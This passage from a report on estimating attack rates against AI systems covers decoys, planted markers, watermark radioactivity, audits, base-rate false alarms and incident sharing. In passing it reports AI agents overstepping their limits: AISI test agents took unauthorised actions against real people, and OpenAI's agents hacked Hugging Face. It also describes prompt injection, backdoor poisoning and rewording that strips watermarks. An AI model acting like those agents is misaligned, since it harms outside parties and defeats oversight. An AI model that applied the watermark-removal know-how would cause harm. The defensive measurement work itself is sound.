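| Elzer and colleagues | June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 |

About 79% of the requests that Elzer and colleagues recorded were only for information about the server and its models. A few sources tried to read stored passwords or install cryptocurrency-mining software.

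The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Two addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions in eleven days, and GreyNoise thinks security researchers were probably behind the other campaign. The decoy's design also affects the number of requests. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, the two simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and the two more realistic ones received 87,584, although about the same number of addresses contacted each pair. A defender who wants an attempt rate should therefore count campaigns where possible, or at least addresses.

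These decoys provide little information about the company's four attacks. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, and their design excluded poisoning. To learn about hidden instructions in email, the firm with the email assistant would need a decoy inbox, an assistant to read it and some invented customer records. This setup would catch mass mailings but probably miss an attacker who had researched the firm and knew which inboxes were real.

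Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) cite a hacking agent that correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues, and 19% of the time when it didn't. Their own decoys make an attacking agent do something revealing, such as write a change request, before it gets what it was looking for. From the results, they could tell which of 15 language models was behind an attack about 90% of the time. This could help a defender work out whether a thousand requests came from one operation or many.

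A long-running decoy from Palisade Research shows how slowly rare events accumulate. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the decoy, which looks for AI agents among ordinary hackers and so counts AI systems as attackers, not targets. It identifies them using response times and hidden instructions that a language model might follow. In its first few weeks, it recorded 800,000 hacking attempts and six possible AI agents. By December 2025, according to Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page, the totals were 16.6 million interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 were attempts from only seven addresses. The method may also be getting less sensitive because developers train newer models to resist hidden instructions, so a flat count could conceal a rise in AI attackers.

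### Planted markers

A defender can detect theft by planting something that exists nowhere else and waiting for it to turn up. Reddit (2025) did this before suing the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, and compared its marker to the marked banknotes used to catch bank robbers. The Decoder reported that Reddit created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that the post's content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. Reddit argues in its complaint that this proves the content came from scraped Google results. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with other AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*.

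A unique marker produces almost no false alarms, but a single one can't show how much someone copied. Reddit's allegation that the scrapers accessed almost three billion search pages in two weeks can't have come from one test post. Planting more markers makes copying easier to detect and measure. Someone who copies a random 1% of a site has a 1% chance of copying any given marker, but about a 95% chance of copying at least one of 300. The share of markers that turn up gives an estimate of the share of the site copied.

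Markers can also reveal model extraction. A developer can make its model slightly favour certain words according to a secret key. This watermark is "radioactive" if another model trained on the output inherits the preference. To test for this, *TextSeal* (2026) feeds passages from the original model's output to the suspected copy and checks whether the copy's predictions lean towards the favoured words. The test needs access to those predictions, which a competitor may not provide.

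A thief can weaken the mark. *Asking Back* (Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi, 2026) cites research in which rewording the stolen answers before training removed word-level marks but kept the knowledge. It proposes instead marking how a model interacts with people, which an owner can check by talking to the suspect model. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a mark can pass to a student model trained only on the original model's scores, not its text. The mark was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

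For stolen training data, Raff and colleagues suggest keeping a clean copy offline and putting marks in the working copy. These marks reveal a theft only if it succeeds and the thief uses the material somewhere the owner can look. A match can show that extraction happened, but finding no match is weak evidence of how often people try.

### Logs and audits

The email firm's empty log justified turning down its $30,000 defence only if the firm would notice more than one attempt in 20. A fuller log can raise the share of attempts it notices. If the firm records what its assistant read, where the text came from and which tools the assistant used next, staff can search old records for a technique that nobody knew about at the time. But a complete archive of customers' emails is itself worth stealing.

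Logs also provide the totals needed to calculate how often something happens. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs of one test. Because AISI knew the total number of runs, it could report that this happened in 8% of them. These were agents misbehaving during a test, not outsiders attacking an AI system.

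A log records only what passes through its owner's systems. Anthropic could link the accounts behind the extraction campaigns it reported, but *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that thieves also spread their queries across resellers. A company that sells its model through resellers may see only part of a campaign.

In the random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend, staff carefully check the right answer for each sampled prediction, so they don't need to know what an attack looks like in a log. An audit puts a ceiling on the share of attacks even if the sample contains a few. For a sample of 3,000 of the invented company's fraud decisions, the ceiling is 0.1% if staff find no attacks, about 0.16% if they find one and 0.21% if they find two. The sample has to include decisions the model was confident about, because a successful evasion attack may produce a confident decision.

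Audits work badly for rare attacks. The company's evasion defence breaks even at 16.7 successful attacks a year. If its detector makes a million decisions a year, staff would have to audit about 180,000 of them without finding an attack to show that the rate was below break-even. At five minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours. The company could instead audit large transactions more heavily to learn more about the most costly attacks, as long as it picked transactions at random within each size group.

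### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

An automatic detector can check far more material than an auditor, but when attacks are rare, most of its alarms can be false. The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on 8 pages per million. At that rate, a detector that flags 99% of such pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would raise about 8 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones per million pages, so less than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

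Bayes' rule gives the probability of an injection, I, once there has been an alarm, A:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

With these figures,

P(I | A) = (0.000008 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000008 × 0.99 + 0.999992 × 0.001) ≈ 0.8%

In a million pages, the detector finds about eight injections and wrongly flags about 1,000 clean pages, so only one alarm in 127 is right. Catching every injection would barely raise that share. To make half the alarms right, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.0008%.

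Axelsson (2000) made this argument about ordinary computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, the base rate is 2 intrusion records in every 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector flagged every intrusion record. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions because figures for real ones were hard to get. He also cited studies of people who monitor power stations and factories, which suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

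The same detector is much more informative when it doesn't flag a page. Only about one in 12 million of the pages it passes as clean contains an injection, provided that real injections resemble the ones it was tested on.

One remedy is to check each alarm with a second detector. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 89% of the pages that both flagged would be real injections. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an article that quotes a malicious prompt could easily fool both. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for ordinary intrusion alarms, instead of acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

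False alarms are less of a problem when counting attacks, because nobody has to respond immediately. A company whose assistants read 12.5 million pages a year would get about 12,600 alarms. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 420 hours, but the company could roughly estimate what share were real from a random sample of 1,000. It couldn't get a reliable count by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total, because if the true false-alarm rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the error would be larger than the number of injections.

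### Measuring together

Poisoning is too rare for the hypothetical company to measure alone. But if 375 similar companies that would notice a backdoor went a year without a successful attack, they could put the rate below the company's break-even rate of 0.008. Perfect information would be worth about $3.7 million a year to the group, so a $1 million study could be worth buying at about $2,700 per company. Each company would do better, though, if the others paid and it read the results.

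As of late 2026, many of the systems for such sharing are still only proposals. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database and the US standards agency NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like NASA's for aviation. They also want companies to be required to disclose severe incidents. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a standard format for security alerts and an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would pool them. Their report is about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a threat that they write policymakers similarly lack an empirical basis for judging. They add that attackers spread their activity over several providers, so no single provider sees enough of it.

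Companies are understandably reluctant to share data, because a report could help someone sue them, frighten customers or show other attackers what works. An insurer may see its claims records as an advantage over competitors, although Trout and colleagues expect that advantage to fade quickly because AI changes so fast. Anonymous reporting removes some of these worries, but the resulting count can't be turned into a rate unless someone also records how many companies took part and what they could detect. A legal duty to report would cover more companies, but they could still report only the incidents they notice.

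Independent investigators can sometimes examine what a company won't publish. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report, published by the evaluator METR, includes a statement about what OpenAI redacted, so readers can judge how much the company influenced it. An investigation like this can establish how one incident happened, but estimating how often incidents happen would require regular access to many companies' records, including uneventful ones.

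### Choosing the signs in advance

A company that decides to wait should write down what evidence would change its mind, because after an alarming headline almost any evidence can seem like enough to act on. The invented company might adopt these rules.

| Sign | What counts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed loss | An investigator confirms a poisoning loss at one of 100 named, comparable companies | Buy the poisoning defence |
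| Published tool | Working attack code runs unmodified against a product the company uses | Switch off the affected feature within a day, then review |
| New permission | Someone asks to connect the assistant to payments or more records | Recalculate the break-even rate before agreeing |
| Quiet year | None of the 100 companies has a loss, and tests show they would notice most | Cancel or decline the poisoning defence |

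Naming the 100 companies matters because a loss among them is much stronger evidence of the high poisoning rate than a loss anywhere in the world. The 100 companies would have about a 1% chance of at least one successful attack between them in a year at the low rate, and about 86% at the high rate. One confirmed loss would raise the probability of the high rate from 50% to about 99%. If the company instead counted losses worldwide, and 100,000 companies were exposed, it should expect about ten a year even at the low rate, so the first reported loss would be very weak evidence.

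A year with no known losses is useful evidence only if the companies would notice an attack. If they would notice every attack, such a year would lower the probability of the high rate to 12%, and the company should decline the defence. If they would notice one in ten, the probability would fall only to 45%, and the company should still buy it. Counting these years as evidence gives the company a way to drop a defence.

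The limit for a published tool is one day because Zenity Labs saw attackers exploit flaws in AI software within a day of publication. A quarterly risk meeting would be far too late. New permissions are easier to handle because the company controls the timing and can work out the new break-even rate before it grants access. If the email firm's assistant gained access to payments and the loss per successful attack rose from $50,000 to $500,000, the break-even rate would fall from 30 attempts a year to three.

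### The cost of waiting

*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises research in which the value of postponing a security purchase grows with uncertainty, while sharing information brings the purchase forward. Postponing has a cost too, though, and the company can often measure without doing it. Suppose a study would reveal the true poisoning rate after one year, and the rate will stay the same for three. Ignoring the cost of the study, the average gains over three years are:

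- $15,375 from buying the defence for all three years
- $30,000 from going without it for the first year, then deciding
- $35,125 from buying it for the first year, then deciding

So the company should buy and measure at the same time if it can cancel after a year and the study costs less than $19,750. If the vendor insists on a three-year contract, it is better to measure before buying, provided the study costs less than $14,625.

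Those figures are for a company that can absorb a loss during the first year. If a company could be ruined by one attack and would buy the defence anyway, it shouldn't go without that defence for a year just to postpone the expense.

Waiting for another firm to be attacked first can be reasonable if attacks come one at a time, because the first victim among 100 similar firms will be another firm 99% of the time. But if all 100 use the same model and one attack works on all of them, the first loss may reach every firm in the same week. A backdoor could also sit unnoticed in many of them before anyone confirmed a case. Even an early warning won't help if the defence takes 18 months to install and attackers need a day. In those situations the firm should limit what its assistant can reach while it gathers evidence, since it can lift a restriction later but can't recover records that an attacker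 has already copied.
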